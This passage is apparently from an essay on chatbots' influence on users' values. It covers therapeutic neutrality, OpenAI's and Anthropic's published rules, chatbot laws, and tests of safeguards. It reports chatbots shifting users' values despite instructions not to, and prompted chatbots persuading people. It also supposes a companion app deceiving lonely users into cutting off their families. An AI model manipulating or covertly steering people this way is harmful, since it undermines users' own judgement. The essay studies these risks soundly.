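Therapists' experience suggests that strict neutrality is impossible, so chatbots probably could not fully meet a requirement to be neutral. Every reply responds to some of what a person has said and leaves out the rest. Bascuñán and colleagues interviewed 15 expert therapists and 13 former clients in Chile, and those who considered therapy value-free were all clients except one therapist. In an earlier Chilean survey by Bascuñán, about two-thirds of both therapists and clients said that therapists'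 personal values affect the therapy.

Leaving every decision to the client is not neutral either. Bascuñán and colleagues cite sociologists who link psychotherapy to modern individualistic societies, which treat personal autonomy as a supreme value. The therapists they interviewed disagreed about what autonomy means. Some saw it as deciding with full information, and others as deciding within one's relationships or with guidance. A chatbot that always asks "What do *you* want?" favours one of these ideas over the others.

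Neutrality can also be unhelpful. *Ethical dilemmas in the development of college psychological counseling* argues that many clients in East Asian cultures expect guidance from an authority and may disengage from a counsellor who rigidly withholds it. If a woman tells a chatbot that her husband hits her, it fails her by giving equal weight to staying and leaving.

These are good objections to neutrality as an absolute rule, but they don't justify unlimited influence. A referee can't be perfectly impartial, but we still distinguish good referees from bad ones. A chatbot could firmly favour a few things that nearly everyone wants from a helper, such as honesty and the user's physical safety, and be much more reserved about ranking career, family and faith. Developers would have to decide which values to favour firmly, and people with unusual values would sometimes disagree with their choices.

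### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish and periodically revise long documents on how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. Models should describe the significant positions on contested questions fairly, but they need not pretend to be balanced about violations of basic human rights.

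The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. As a check, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

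OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are similar on manipulation but differ more on diversity. OpenAI mainly wants each user to be free to reach her own view. Anthropic shares this concern but also considers society as a whole. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people at once, and to avoid flattening the world's diversity, which comes close to naming homogenization as a harm.

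Neither company can prevent influence just by writing a rule against it. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three chatbots shifted people's reported values even though they were instructed not to promote any value. Anthropic's check would not catch such a shift, because Claude can't disclose an influence it hasn't detected. OpenAI's rule is more useful because it covers selective emphasis, which researchers can measure by comparing replies to many users. Both companies could publish such measurements for conversations about family, work and faith.

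### What the law covers

Legislators have begun to regulate AI therapy and companion chatbots, mainly in response to suicides and to products that pose as clinicians. The table summarises some of the main laws as they were first passed.

| Jurisdiction | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and label any advertising |
| Nevada (2025) | Companies may not present AI as able to provide professional mental health care |
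| Illinois (2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic decisions to AI |
| New York (2025) | Companion chatbots must remind users that they are not human and respond to signs of suicidal thinking |
| California (2025) | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors |
| European Union (2024) | AI may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause significant harm |

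None of these American laws addresses influence on values. Utah's rule on advertising comes closest, because it requires a chatbot to reveal one kind of motive. Illinois has the strictest law, but it concerns therapy, which a general-purpose chatbot isn't providing when it discusses a job offer with Nadia.

The European ban could in principle cover an attempt to change someone's values. It would apply to a companion app that deceived lonely users into cutting off their families, if the harm was significant. It probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that made millions of people slightly more concerned with personal success, because the chatbot wouldn't be using a deceptive technique and people wouldn't agree that the result was harmful. A law that did cover this case would be difficult to write, because a legislature that specified which values chatbots may encourage would itself be promoting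 values on a large scale.

### How well safeguards work

Warnings are the safeguard with the best evidence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered fifteen political questions.

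Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48 per cent (with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points), or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, and there was no sign that it worked better on some topics than others, or against emotional appeals than factual ones.

Because of regression to the mean, the percentage understates the warning's effect. The chatbot argued against most participants' initial positions, so part of the change in the unwarned group would have happened anyway, and no warning could have prevented it. If unwarned people moved 8 points, 2 of them through regression, and warned people moved 4, then the warning removed 4 of the 6 points of actual persuasion, or two-thirds rather than half. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that they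 changed their minds, which could make the warning look more effective than it was.

In other studies, however, warnings did not reliably protect people from an AI that argued about conspiracy theories or from biased writing suggestions. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. They measured attitudes immediately after a single conversation, so it is unknown whether a warning still helps someone who has seen it every day for a year.

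A warning for emotional support would also need different wording. The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade, but ordinary chatbots usually aren't, and telling a distressed person that a chatbot may be trying to manipulate her could drive her away from useful help. An accurate warning would be milder, for example that chatbots tend to take the user's side and have no information about the other people involved. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a warning affects values.

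Bergin's remedy, stating one's values, has been tested only indirectly. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave some participants the general warning and also told them which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, a difference well within chance. Knowing the direction of the influence therefore added little or nothing, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of a few points. A chatbot's statement of its values would also have to be accurate. Its answers to a values questionnaire may not match its advice, so the developer would have to base the statement on real conversations.

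Asking a chatbot for several perspectives could help a user examine the chatbot's reasons. Marta could read how her brother might see their father, and what someone from a more traditional family would consider. But the same model would choose and describe all the perspectives, and might make one more appealing. Offering several perspectives also may not preserve diversity. In the deliberative polls, people heard from neighbours and experts who disagreed, and the participants' opinions became less varied. That seems acceptable if they understood the subject better, but it means that a safeguard for individual judgement can reduce the variety of opinions in the population.

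The last proposal is to monitor users' values over time. For individuals, the measurements are too crude. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.7)) = 0.77

in units of the spread between people. A user's score would have to change by about 1.5 standard deviations before anyone could be confident that the change was more than error. The shifts that Rahman and colleagues found were about a third of that size. And if a developer flagged every change that exceeded this threshold, error alone would produce some 50,000 false alarms among a million users whose values had stayed the same.

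Averages are much more precise. If scores at the two times correlate at 0.5, a comparison of 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people who don't use chatbots would usually detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The same data would show whether users' values were becoming less varied. Finding similar people would be the hard part, since those who avoid chatbots probably already differ from users in their values.

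Monitoring also has risks. A record of how much someone cares about religion, power or tradition would help anyone who wanted to manipulate her, and a company that holds it might be tempted to use it to keep her talking. Independent researchers could instead recruit volunteers, survey them once or twice a year, and give developers only the averages and the spread.
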